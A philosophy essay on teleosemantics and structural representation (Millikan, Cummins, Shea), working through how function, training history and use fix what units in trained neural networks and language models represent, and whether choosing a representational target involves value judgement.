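So far, functions have helped fix only the target. Millikan argues that Cummins also needs them to fix content, because isomorphism alone does not supply a mapping rule. Mathematicians start with structures whose objects and relations they have already specified. Ink on a sheet of paper or a pattern in a computer's memory has no such specification, and there are countless ways to pick out its parts and the relations between them.

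A lift that serves three floors provides a small example. Its controller records where the lift is by storing 1, 2 or 3. Let R hold between two numbers that differ by one, and let S hold between two adjacent floors. There are two ways to pair the numbers with the floors that preserve these relations:

f: 1 → ground, 2 → first, 3 → second

g: 1 → second, 2 → first, 3 → ground

The numbers 1 and 2 differ by one, and both pairings take them to adjacent floors. The same goes for 2 and 3. Now suppose the lift is at the ground floor and the controller stores 1. This is correct under f and wrong under g. So even though we know that the controller is supposed to represent the lift's current position, and we know which number it has stored, we can't say whether it has made a mistake.

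Adding direction to the structure does not exclude g, because f pairs "greater than" with "above", g pairs it with "below", and both relations are equally real. The other four one-to-one pairings also each preserve some relation. For example, let 1 stand for the ground floor, 2 for the second and 3 for the first. We can define a relation on the floors that matches R by saying that it holds between two floors when their numbers differ by one. It then holds between ground and second and between second and first, but not between ground and first. This relation is odd, but Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, points out that natural relations have no mathematical priority over odd ones, and he gives a general recipe for constructing odd ones.

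The pairing that matters is f, because the controller's motor routine works only if the numbers follow it. When someone calls the lift, the routine subtracts the stored number from the number of the floor it was called from, then raises the lift by that many floors, or lowers it if the result is negative. Under f, a call from the second floor to a lift at the ground floor gives 3 − 1 = 2, and the lift goes up two floors. Under g, the same call gives 1 − 3 = −2, and the routine would have to lower the lift two floors below the ground floor.

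In Millikan's theory, a representation's consumer, the part of the system that uses it, generally plays this role. The producer's function is to make something the consumer can use, so the producer has to follow the rule the consumer is built to read by. Her standard example is the dance a honeybee uses to tell other bees where to find nectar. If the dancer rotates the dance by 20 degrees, the direction it indicates also rotates by 20 degrees. Many other rules would pair dances with directions, but this one held when earlier dances led bees to nectar, so it explains why bees still dance and follow dances.

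Cummins denies that the consumer matters in this way. As Millikan reports his view, a representation can be correct even if it is upside down for the part of the system that has to use it. She finds this peculiar because using a correct representation could then make a system break down. For example, a lift controller that followed g would send the lift to the basement even though every number it stored was isomorphic to the lift's position under some pairing.

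A representational scheme could supply the missing rule, but Millikan thinks this only makes sense if it is the scheme the system is designed to use, which reintroduces functions. She leaves it to Cummins to explain how else content could be determinate. His *Reply to Millikan* (2000) appeared in the same issue of *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* as her review.

Errors would still be possible if functions fixed the rule. The design of the motor routine fixes f permanently, but a faulty sensor may make the controller store 2, which stands for the first floor, when the lift is at the ground floor. Shea goes further than Millikan and argues that even in Millikan's theory, functions alone fix content and the requirement of isomorphism adds nothing.

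Millikan's approach also gives simple detectors more content than Cummins allows them. A beaver slaps the water with its tail when there is danger, and other beavers flee. The slap has hardly any internal structure, but Ryder and colleagues explain that its time and place vary with those of the danger, which is enough for a mapping rule. Millikan takes the slap's content to be that there is danger here and now, while Cummins assigns nearly all of that to the target. On either account, the claim that the slap is about danger, and not about there being enough oxygen to flee, depends on the slap's function.

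### Are functions in the eye of the beholder?

John Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), denies that nature contains any functions for such theories to use. Biologists can discover that hearts pump blood and that this keeps animals alive. In Searle's view, calling pumping the heart's *function* adds something they did not discover, because it treats survival as an end worth serving. If we cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, we would say that the heart's function was to thump, without being wrong about circulation.

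The philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver defends a related view of mechanisms. A mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something, and which parts belong to it depends on what the investigator wants to explain. Once a neuroscientist has chosen a phenomenon, which parts contribute to it is a matter of fact, but the causal facts alone do not determine which phenomenon to explain. This is close to Cummins' 1975 view. The investigator must be interested in circulation, for example, but need not think it is good.

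Selected functions offer a direct answer to both. Animals whose hearts pumped well left descendants with similar hearts. This would have happened even if nobody had ever been interested in how blood circulates, and a later interest in the sound hearts make would not change it.

Searle can object that this changes the subject, since a history of selection explains why hearts exist, not what they ought to do. Millikan concedes part of this. Ryder and colleagues explain that she offers a theoretical definition, to be judged by what it explains, and not an analysis of what biologists or anyone else ordinarily mean by "function". Shea says more explicitly that biological function and the content of unconscious representations are both descriptive categories. If a target only has to supply a standard of correctness, a descriptive category may be enough, since the controller is wrong about the floor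 whether or not it ought to be right.

Craver's point is harder to dismiss. The history of selection is one fact about hearts among many, and somebody has to decide to measure errors against it. A good answer would show that selection, or something like it, is the right standard for reasons that don't depend on us.

### Task functions

Shea tries to give such an answer. Organisms often bring about the same outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder may slip on the branch, recover, climb round an obstacle and still get the nuts. In the past, achieving such outcomes also tended to keep the animal alive, teach it to do the same again or help its ancestors to reproduce. Shea argues that this robustness and this history occur together for natural reasons, so when we find them in a system we can infer much else about it.

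He therefore defines a task function as an output F of a system S that meets two conditions:

- S produces F in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions, and
- natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the organism's survival has systematically stabilised F, or someone designed S to produce it.

Shea illustrates this with a device that moves along a line and always ends up at a place called T, where there is a power source. To put numbers on his example, suppose that T is 10 metres from the start of the line. The device contains a fixed number, t = 10, and a register r that normally matches its distance from the start. It computes

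δ = t − r

and drives its wheels accordingly until δ is zero. At 4 metres, δ is 6 and the device moves forward. If someone pushes it to 13 metres, δ is −3 and it comes back. It reaches T robustly, and it is still running because it has reached T and recharged before, so reaching T is a task function.

Suppose that interference adds 2 to r. The device stops when r is 10, which now happens at 8 metres, so it fails to recharge. We can explain the failure by saying that r misrepresented where the device was. According to Shea, r represents distance from the start because its correlation with that distance explains how the device reaches T.

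Task functions belong to whole systems, whereas the functions in the 1975 definition belong to components. Shea still explains a system's success by dividing it into parts and asking what each contributes, much as Cummins proposed. But in Shea's account, the system's behaviour and history, rather than the analyst, determine which capacity is to be explained (Cummins' ψ). If this works, it removes the most serious tension between the 1975 paper and the 1996 book.

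On Shea's account, a behaviour can also have a function without being good for anyone. A rat can learn to press a lever that sends electric current to the reward centres of its brain. Shea accepts that this behaviour acquires a task function through learning, though it neither helps the rat survive nor benefits its descendants. An engineer could likewise design a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up.

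### Indeterminacy and Swampman

Histories of selection are often compatible with several descriptions of what a mechanism is for, so the disjunction problem arises again for targets. Frogs have visual neurons that respond to dark moving dots, and the frogs snap at whatever causes the response. Usher (2004) explains that on theories like Millikan's, these neurons represent flies, because encounters with flies led the frog's ancestors to develop the response. But the flies they caught were also food, and were small, dark and moving. Neander's theory, as Shea describes it, allows for a function of responding to small dark moving objects. When the neurons respond to a pellet flicked past the frog, the response is wrong if their target is flies and right if it is small dark moving objects.

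Some histories fix a function more precisely than others. Infants have a mechanism for learning to recognise people by their faces. When it produces a new disposition to track one particular person, Shea thinks tracking that person is plausibly the disposition's function. Classical conditioning, the process by which Pavlov's dog came to connect a bell with food, is much more general. All we can say about a newly learned association is that it should track something useful that correlates with the input. Its function becomes more specific only when the animal begins to act on it and the results reinforce the behaviour.

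Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that no available theory based on information or biological function yields content as fine-grained as we usually assume mental representations to have. Even if she is right, selection history still rules out many descriptions. We may not be able to tell from it whether the frog's neurons are for flies or for food, but we can tell that they are not for pellets. An interpreter who writes "fly" is therefore choosing among the descriptions that the history allows.

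One animal can also have several histories that give it conflicting functions. The rat's lever-pressing succeeds when judged by what it has learned but fails when judged by what its ancestors needed. Some male spiders mate even though the female will eat them, which makes sense as a product of evolution but does nothing for the spider's survival. Shea accepts such conflicts. This seems right, but it means that a representation could be correct relative to one function and wrong relative to another, so anyone who calls it an error would have to say which function they mean.

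The best-known objection concerns things with no history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. If functions require a history of selection, Swampman's heart has no function, although it pumps blood normally. On that view his visual system has no function either, so it can't misrepresent anything. Causal-role functions don't depend on history, so by the 1975 definition Swampman's heart has the function of pumping as soon as it starts beating.

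Shea accepts part of this conclusion and tries to make it less strange. He imagines two monkeys that lightning has created in a swamp. One reaches accurately for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right. Shea argues that at the moment of their creation neither is right or wrong in any substantial sense, even though it is natural to say that the second is getting it wrong. Once the first monkey has picked up and eaten a few grapes, its reaching has helped keep it alive and has been reinforced, and error becomes possible. According to theories based only on evolutionary history, the monkey would have no representations even after a long life of learning.

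Some philosophers prefer to define a thing's functions by what it is likely to contribute to survival or reproduction in the future, rather than by its history. Swampman's heart would then have a function immediately. Shea objects that almost any effect would help an organism in some circumstances, so there would be far too many functions. He adds that a future benefit cannot explain why the organism behaves as it does now.

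Swamp cases also challenge the idea that functional architecture fixes targets. Imagine two identical lift controllers, one built by engineers and the other assembled by chance in an earthquake a moment ago. They have the same registers and routines, and their motor routines use the stored number in the same way. If functional architecture is just a system's present organisation, the two controllers share it, but if functions depend on history or design, only the engineers' controller has a target.

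Cummins could reply that how the routines use the register is enough to give both controllers the same target. He would then have to explain what makes one pattern of use the design and another a fault. If the sensor in the accidental controller stores 2 at the ground floor, nothing in the controller's history makes that a malfunction, and the lift's odd behaviour is as much a part of its present organisation as the rest of its behaviour. An engineer who called it a mistake would be assuming that the lift is meant to carry people to the right floor.

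## What architecture, training and use each fix in a trained network

A trained neural network falls between the engineers' lift controller and the accidental one. Engineers choose its network architecture, its training data and the quantity that training should reduce, so the result isn't an accident, but they don't assign jobs to its inner parts the way they would assign a register the job of storing the current floor. If Cummins is right that functional architecture fixes targets, such a network has targets only if some of its parts are intenders, so we need some idea of where to look for the intenders.

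### Looking for intenders

A network's output units look like intenders because of how other software uses them. An image classifier typically has one output unit for each category and comes with a file that lists the categories in order, for example horse, cow, dog. The display software finds the most active output unit and prints the name at that place on the list. It treats the activation of unit 1 as a score for "horse", much as the chess program's routines treat whatever is in CURRENT_POSITION as the current position.

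Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, similarly holds that the numbers in a network's input and output layers stand for things like height in centimetres or points per game because people take them to. Duede denies that we can simply extend this interpretation to the inside of the network. Duede thinks the available evidence doesn't justify a general belief that single hidden units or weights represent single aspects of whatever the network models.

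Hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, have no file of names and no display software. Their activations directly affect only other units, through the weights that connect them. A hidden intender would therefore have to be a unit or direction together with whatever the later layers do with its activation. Cummins' distinction between how a system is built and what it currently contains applies fairly well once training has ended, because the weights stay the same from one image to the next while the activations change. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, likewise distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights from those of its activation vectors. Cummins' distinction is less clear during training, since what the network learns goes into the weights.

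### Why layers and connections are not enough

Suppose the classifier's last layer computes a score for each category:

o = U·h + c

Here h is the list of activations in the layer before, U has one row of weights for each category, and c is a list of constants. To keep the arithmetic small, let there be two hidden units with activations h = (2, 1), let c be zero, and let the rows of U be

horse (1, 0), cow (0, 1), dog (−1, 1).

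The scores are 2, 1 and −1, so the software prints "horse". If we swap the first two rows of U and the first two names in the file, the scores become 1, 2 and −1. The second score is now the highest and the second name is now "horse", so the software still prints "horse". Its answers for all other images also stay the same, although the horse score has moved from unit 1 to unit 2.

The same holds for any reordering P of the categories. The new scores are PU·h + Pc = P·o, the old scores in a new order, and the category names are reordered to match. The layers, connections and operations are the same in every version, so the network architecture does not determine whether unit 1 or unit 2 is the horse unit.

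We can exchange hidden units in the same way. If we reorder them and the columns of U to match, the scores don't change. Training doesn't favour any order either. If we reorder the starting weights and the labels, gradient descent takes the same steps with the units reordered. The order of names in a file determines which output unit becomes the horse unit, and the random starting weights partly determine which hidden unit comes to respond to horses.

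Neither Cummins nor Duede discusses this case, and the argument refutes only a claim about network architecture that Cummins did not make. A variable in the chess program keeps its target at a new memory address, just as it does under a new name, as long as every routine still finds it there. A defender of Cummins can say the same about the classifier. Its functional architecture includes the trained weights and everything downstream that uses a unit's activation, and these do distinguish the horse unit from the cow unit.

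This reply is good but incomplete. Suppose someone swaps the first two names in the file without swapping the weights. The classifier now prints "cow" for every horse. We would say that the file is wrong, but the present organisation of the weights, the file and the display software is equally consistent with the file being right and unit 1 responding to the wrong animal. We say the file is wrong because we know that training raised unit 1's score for pictures labelled "horse", or because we know what the users want.

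Architecture still limits which targets a network can represent correctly. If a classifier has three outputs, none of them for zebras, and converts them into probabilities that must add up to one, it cannot report a zebra. If its job is to name the animal in any picture, it must get every zebra wrong. Mallory gives a subtler example from language models. An attention head compares the vectors for two tokens by multiplying them, so later computations can depend on how the vectors are related. Mallory contrasts this with a recurrent network, which compresses what it has read into a single vector and has no operation for comparing the originals. In Mallory's view, a relation between two vehicles can represent a relation between two things only if some operation exploits the relation between the vehicles. The architecture determines which relations are available to exploit, but the network needs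 training to use any of them.

### A unit that fires on cows at dusk

In an invented example, a hidden unit in an image classifier fires on 1,000 pictures, of which 900 show horses, 60 show cows at dusk and 40 show statues of horses. The unit's error rate, the share of these firings that are false alarms, depends on what it is supposed to fire on (its target).

| Target of the unit | Firings in error | Error rate |
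|---|---|---|
| Horses | 60 cows and 40 statues | 10% |
| What annotators call a horse, statues included | 60 cows | 6% |
| Horse-like outlines | None | 0% |

Each row describes the same unit, with the same weights and firings. The choice of target also affects when not firing counts as a miss. If the unit doesn't fire on 300 horses that face the camera and have no horse-like outline, that counts as 300 misses when the target is horses and none when it is horse-like outlines.

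In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between a philosopher and an AI alignment researcher, Petersen and Wentworth use a similar case to explain the disjunction problem to interpretability researchers. Wentworth imagines a network that removes noise from pictures. When it receives a picture of a cow at night, its horse direction becomes active, and it cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse. The direction could still represent horses, and its activation for the cow could be a mistake. But a researcher who wants a direction that is active when and only when there is a horse might dismiss it as polysemantic.

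Wentworth presents Millikan's theory of functions as one way to allow for misrepresentation, which methods based on correlation alone don't address, but he is not committed to the theory. On this theory, a direction represents horses if training optimised it to be active when horses are present, even if the optimisation was imperfect. An interpreter would then have to study the pressures during training as well as the finished network.

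Their proposal gives a fairly definite answer for the invented unit if we know how it was trained. Suppose that annotators labelled statues "horse" and cows at dusk "cow", and consider only those two categories. The usual measure of loss for one picture is L = −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the annotator's label. The effect on the loss of a small increase in the unit's activation h is then

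∂L/∂h = Σ uᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ)

where uᵢ is the weight from the unit to the score for category i, pᵢ is the probability the network gives that category, and yᵢ is 1 for the annotator's label and 0 otherwise. Let the weights be 2 for horse and −1 for cow, and suppose the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 for both a statue and a cow at dusk.

Statue: 2(0.9 − 1) − 1(0.1 − 0) = −0.3

Cow: 2(0.9 − 0) − 1(0.1 − 1) = 2.7

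A higher activation would reduce the loss on the statue but increase it on the cow, so training strengthens the unit's response to the statue and weakens its response to the cow by nine times as much. This supports the 6% figure.

That answer depends on which pictures were in the training data. If there were no statues and no cows at dusk, then horses, things annotators call horses, and horse-like outlines always occurred together, and we can't tell from the training history which of them the unit is for. One commenter on Petersen and Wentworth's dialogue makes this objection about the brain. Perhaps none of our ancestors ever saw a cow at night, so nothing selected against responding to one. The commenter suggests considering future selection instead, so that a response was a malfunction if it would later lead to a correction. But this gives no answer for a network that nobody intends to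 train again.

### Testing a firing by its predictions

Another commenter rejects the appeal to selection and argues that a horse neuron's response to a cow at night is a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. If the observer expects brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, the neuron may just mean "horse or cow at night". But if the observer confidently expects a horse and the torch reveals a cow, the prediction was objectively wrong. The commenter wants to allow for mistakes about things that never mattered to anyone's survival, such as the difference between a star and a comet.

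The proposal requires no history, so it could apply even to a lift controller assembled by an earthquake. It resembles Cummins' idea that a target depends on what the rest of the system treats a representation as being about. In Wentworth's example, the later layers fill in a horse where there was a cow, and the prediction is clearly bad.

The invented unit is a harder case. Nine out of ten of its firings are on horses. Suppose the later layers respond to each firing by giving "horse" a probability of 0.9. These predictions are calibrated, so we could extend the commenter's example of equal probabilities and say that the unit means "probably a horse" and that none of its firings was a mistake. If the later layers gave "horse" a probability of 0.99 instead, they would be overconfident, and that would be an error to correct. Since training with the loss above rewards calibrated probabilities,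 this test may find few errors in a well-trained network, even one that responds to many cows.

The test also assumes that we know what the network's outputs are predictions of. A noise-removing network predicts the clean picture because training compared its output with the clean picture. A classifier just produces scores, and, as we saw, something besides its present organisation has to connect those scores with horses. The test can therefore derive a standard of correctness for the hidden units from the standard for the outputs, but it doesn't explain where the standard for the outputs comes from.

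### What would lower the loss and what did

A defender of the historical answer might say that a unit's target is whatever lowers the loss. This sounds like the view Cummins rejects, that the target is whatever the system needs to represent to succeed. Whether the two are the same depends on whether "lowers the loss" means *would* lower it on this occasion or *did* lower it during training.

If the correct response is whatever would lower the loss now, the two conceptions are the same, and the target depends on faults elsewhere in the network. Suppose that damage to the classifier changes its weights on the unit's output from 2 and −1 to −2 and 1. The unit's firing now reduces the score for "horse", so the network would do better if the unit stayed silent on horses, and silence would become the correct response. It is more natural to say that the unit still detects horses and that the later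 layers use its signal wrongly. Cummins' trout example raised the same problem, since the trout would miss its prey if it represented the insect's position correctly.

The historical version avoids this, because damage after training doesn't change what the unit did during training. It also allows for lucky errors, since a firing can help on one occasion for reasons unrelated to why training produced the response. Cummins said little about what it means for a design to contain an assumption. A history of this kind might explain it for a network that nobody designed in detail, though Cummins doesn't propose this himself.

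A loss function can nevertheless reward inaccuracy. Suppose that missing a horse incurs ten times the loss of a false alarm. If the probability of a horse is p, staying silent has an expected loss of 10p and firing has an expected loss of 1 − p, so firing is better whenever p is greater than 1/11. Training might then produce a unit that fires on anything with more than about a 9% chance of being a horse. One could say that the unit's target is a horse and it makes many minor mistakes, or that its target is a 9% chance of a horse and it makes hardly any mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, take the first view of animals that often react to predators that aren't there. They call the false alarms systematic misrepresentation, which they think is sensible to accept. The loss function alone doesn't support their view, but Cummins' distinction between accuracy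 and effectiveness does.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

The historical answer also assumes that training can give parts functions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that it can, because patterns of weights that reduce a network's prediction error tend to persist, as do traits that improve an organism's fitness. They admit that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes each weight in a direction that should reduce the loss. They consider this difference irrelevant because either process gives us a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

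They are probably right about randomness. Breeders who could choose mutations would not deprive the resulting animals' hearts of a function. But there is another difference, which they don't discuss. Millikan's functions depend on what earlier copies of a thing actually did, whereas gradient descent usually works on a single network without making competing copies. At each step it calculates what a small change would do to the loss and makes the change:

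new weight = old weight − η·∂L/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A weight therefore changes because of an estimated effect, not because it has already had that effect. Later steps tend to reverse a change that turns out badly, so what the weight actually does still helps to explain why it keeps its value. This is closer to learning from feedback than to natural selection. Shea counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, but anyone who requires a line of copies would have to deny functions to most parts of a network or count its successive versions as copies.

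An engineer can record every step of a network's training, but we have no such record of how the heart evolved. With plain gradient descent, a weight's final value is its starting value plus the sum of all its changes, so the engineer could use the record to work out how much each picture contributed.

It is less clear that the functions belong to the parts we want to label. A commenter on Petersen and Wentworth's dialogue points out that a later circuit may correct a detector's errors, and that selection acts on the network as a whole. Suppose the invented unit adds 3 to the horse score for a cow at dusk, and another unit, which responds only to cows at dusk, subtracts 3. The output is correct and the difference between p and y is close to zero, so training hardly changes either unit. We could say that the horse unit made an error and the other unit corrected it, or that both did what training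 had fitted them to do. Gradient descent can't settle which description is right, because although it computes a separate derivative for every weight, each derivative depends on all the other weights.

According to a further comment, a network could recognise objects perfectly with components that respond to "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", if it had enough of them and combined them well. None of these components would have the function of detecting horses, although the network as a whole might. If trained networks are like this, their output units have targets that we could state in ordinary words, but many hidden units do not. Whether they are like this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between parts of a network.

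### Tokens, the world and what people write

The labels on training pictures at least suggest what a classifier's outputs are for. Language models are first pre-trained without such labels. The model takes part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training makes the token that actually comes next more probable. Petersen concludes that a language model that outputs "the Earth is flat" is wrong by our standards but not by its own, since it may have predicted the text very well.

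The target of activations inside such a model could be the next token, some state of the world, or the way people describe the world. These usually coincide, but they can differ. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland has just moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. If the target is the world, the model should complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Kraków". If the target is the next token or what people write about Poland, the answer is still "Warsaw". In an essay by a student who is bad at geography, the next token after "the capital of Australia is" may well be "Sydney", although the capital is Canberra and most people describe it as such.

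Coelho Mollo and Millière consider whether activations can be about the world without people to interpret them. They call this the Vector Grounding Problem, after Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem of 1990. Harnad compared a symbolic AI program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. A language model uses vectors instead of symbols, but its vectors also seem to lead only to other vectors.

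Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that connecting the vectors with pictures doesn't solve the problem, because the model's representations of pictures also need a connection with the world. They call this connection referential grounding. It requires that internal states carry information about things in the world and have acquired, through selection or learning, the function of carrying it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the information connecting a model to the world is easy to find. Cats affect what people write about cats, and that writing affects the model. This connection is indirect, but most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still talk about it. The function is harder to establish, because training seems to reward only correct predictions of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this prediction the model's proximate function and look for ultimate functions it might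 serve, such as describing the world accurately.

### Two routes to a function that involves the world

Post-training, the further training that turns a pre-trained model into a chatbot, is one way a network's internal states can acquire a function. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a simple case in which people compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. They argue that this selects internal states for carrying information about the world, because those states help the model give true answers. The model may still make many mistakes, which count as failures to fulfil that function.

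Jumbly Grindrod objects that post-training is too marginal to determine whether a language model has meaning, since pre-training accounts for most of what the model can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that meaning is separate from ability, since a simple organism can have meaningful internal states and a very capable system may have none. A small amount of training could therefore introduce a new standard of correctness without adding much ability.

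The other route uses pre-training alone, and Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about it. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. They cite a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, whose activations encode the state of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein add an experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers, the usual kind of language model, on sequences generated by processes with hidden states. The models' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state, although the models had seen only the sequences. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to produce functions that involve the world only in limited domains, since most text does not follow fixed rules as a game does.

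They also accept a consequence that matters for Cummins' thesis. Suppose one model goes through pre-training and post-training, and another, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights after pre-training alone. Any states that acquired their connection with the world from post-training would have it only in the first model. If this is right, functional architecture, in the sense of trained weights and their present use, does not fix targets. To identify targets, an interpreter with the weights would also need to know how training produced them.

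### Trained on facts or on opinions about them

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for a 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, expresses more doubt about applying existing theories of representation to neural networks. It questions whether training is the kind of learning that can give internal states a representational function. Even if it is, the training data are texts and photographs that people produced, so one would have to show that states of the world, and not just people's representations of them, explain why training selected an internal state. Otherwise the model's representations would be about how certain groups of people represent the world.

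The formula for DPO makes this problem easier to see. If people prefer answer a to answer b, the loss is

L = −log σ(β·[r(a) − r(b)])

where σ is the sigmoid function, β is a positive constant, and r(a) is the logarithm of the probability that the model now gives to a, divided by the probability it gave to a before this training. Nothing in the formula refers to whether a is true. The facts affect the loss only by affecting which answer people prefer. If every judge still believes that Warsaw is the capital after the government has moved to Kraków, training will reinforce "Warsaw" exactly as it did before.

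When judges look things up, both the facts and the judges' beliefs help explain which answers training reinforces. They prefer "Paris" as the capital of France because Paris is the capital. When fact and belief agree, the training history doesn't show which one is the target. If training systematically rewarded popular errors, it would be hard to maintain that it had selected for truth on those subjects. It seems reasonable to say that a model's target is the world where judges checked the facts and human opinion where they didn't, though neither the abstract nor Coelho Mollo and Millière propose this division.

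Training that depends on physical results would give the world a more direct role. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robots whose language models are trained further to turn images and instructions into successful actions. Whether a robot picks up a cup doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. They think the robot SayCan gains nothing of this kind from its body, because its designers attached a finished language model and did not train the model further on the results of the robot's actions. A camera or an arm gives a model new information or abilities, but only training on the results can provide a new function.

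### When structure matches both the world and the text

Activations in language models often share the structure of things in the world. Williams describes a study in which Abdou and colleagues compared activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. They found a modest but significant match, with similar colours producing similar activations. In other models, Gurnee and Tegmark found directions along which the activations for historical events fell in chronological order. Cummins' theory of content seems to count such structures as representations of colours and dates, since he holds that a representation represents whatever shares its structure.

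Williams argues that a model's activations may match the similarities between colours without the model relying on that match. The way people use colour words also reflects these similarities, so the model might rely on a match between its activations and patterns in text, with the match to the colours themselves being a side effect. Williams therefore requires evidence that the model exploits a structural correspondence. This means that later processing must be sensitive to the relations between the activations, and that the model's success at its task must depend on how well those relations match the structure in question.

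Some evidence suggests that later layers use at least some relations between vectors. Merullo and colleagues found that a model answering questions about capitals turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to its activations. Adding the same vector to activations for "China" moved the model towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding this vector can't be the whole mechanism.

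The other requirement depends on the task. To identify the task, Williams uses Shea's theory and asks which results training stabilised. Pre-training rewards probable text whether or not it is true, so the task of a model with no further training is to predict text. Post-training on human preferences can add the task of giving true answers, because the truth of answers helped cause the changes in the model.

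A model whose overall task is to predict text could still use a representation of the world to do so. Williams suggests that, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, a model might first represent the correct capital and then adjust its answer. This resembles the intenders within intenders in Cummins' chess program. The output's target would be the next token, while an earlier part's target would be the actual capital. But the model may have no such part and may instead go straight from one pattern of words to another.

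Williams proposes an experiment to decide between these possibilities. Researchers would adjust a model's activations to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and separately to match the statistics of the words more closely. The two differ because, for example, people may mention Nigeria more often with Lagos than with its capital. The change that improved performance more would indicate which correspondence the model exploits. Performance would mean how accurately the model predicts text if it has only been pre-trained, and how often its answers are true if it has also been trained for truthfulness.

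Chen and colleagues have done part of this experiment. They used probes to find directions that encoded latitude and longitude, then moved the activations for a city closer to its real coordinates or further away. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and moving them closer helped slightly. Williams points out that both models had only been pre-trained, so the researchers should have measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they named the right country. The experiment also didn't test the rival correspondence with patterns in text.

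In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) requires only that a system exploit the information in an internal state and that this enable robust behaviour, not that the behaviour succeed. A traveller who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map of Toronto. This example supports Cummins' view that a representation can have its content however badly a system uses it. Yetman remains neutral on whether language models represent text or the world.

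Cummins' distinction between content and target suggests another way to understand Williams' requirements, although Williams presents them as conditions on content. If activations match both a map of the world and a pattern in text, both could be their content, and what the model exploits would help determine only which one is the target. Researchers could then agree about the structure of the activations but disagree about whether "Warsaw" was an error.

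## The argument that choosing a target requires value judgement

Two researchers could agree about a language model's weights, activations and training history and still disagree about Williams' example, in which the model answers "Warsaw" after Poland has moved its capital. One thinks the model should track the world and calls the answer an error, while the other thinks it should track what people write. Since they agree about all the facts, they seem to differ only in what they want from the model. This suggests that the target depends on what they value. For a single feature, the reasoning goes like this:

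1. To say that a feature represents t is to set a standard by which its activations can be right or wrong.
2. The facts about the network's structure, causal workings and training fit more than one t.
3. To choose among the candidates is to decide what counts as success.
4. A decision about what counts as success is a value judgement.

So to say that a feature represents t is partly to make a value judgement.

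This argument is a reconstruction from several authors, none of whom defends all of it. Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, comes close to the first three premises. She thinks that giving a state a content lets us assess it for accuracy, that several contents usually fit, and that theorists choose between them according to their purposes. But she calls these purposes pragmatic, which falls short of the fourth premise. Searle comes closer to it when he holds that saying the heart's function is to pump blood treats survival as an end worth serving. Noam Chomsky also comes closer. According to Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, he regards "error" and "misrepresentation" as overtly normative words that reflect our parochial interests, and concludes that they have no significant place in a science of the mind.

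### Correctness and obligation

Philosophers have mostly discussed the first premise in connection with words. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagined a sceptic who asks what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". Suppose this person has never added a number as large as 57. Everything they have done with the word then also fits another operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

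One could reply that this person would answer 125, not 5, if asked to add 68 and 57. Kripke objects that this describes only what the person *would* say, whereas the meaning of a word should determine what they *ought* to say.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) traces the best-known argument for a connection between meaning and "ought" to Paul Boghossian. If "green" means green, it is correct to apply the word to an object if and only if the object is green. Boghossian infers that anyone who means green by the word ought to apply it that way. A parallel argument about features would be that if a unit represents horses, it is correct for the unit to fire on horses, and so it ought to.

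The obligation is hard to state even for words. Nobody can apply "green" to every green object, and most people think we have no duty to do the impossible. Some defenders of the argument therefore replace "ought" with "may", so that a speaker may apply the word to an object if and only if it is green.

Anandi Hattiangadi accepts that words have conditions of correct use but denies that meaning therefore prescribes anything, as *Meaning is Normative* (2012), a critical reply to her, explains. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss take a similar view of thoughts in *Against Content Normativity* (2009), where they call the connection between content and correctness "normatively innocent". On this view, correctness sorts uses of a word into two groups, such as true and false, and an "ought" requires a further premise. A speaker who wants people to understand her should generally call green things green,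 but this "should" comes from her wish to be understood.

Their opponents reply that "correct" is itself a normative word. Some point out that a performance of the Moonlight Sonata is correct because the pianist plays the right notes, but that calling it correct says more than that the pianist played those notes. This doesn't settle whether the additional claim is an "ought". Boghossian has since agreed with his critics that correctness does not entail the kind of "ought" they have in mind, though he asks whether a notion has to entail one to count as normative.

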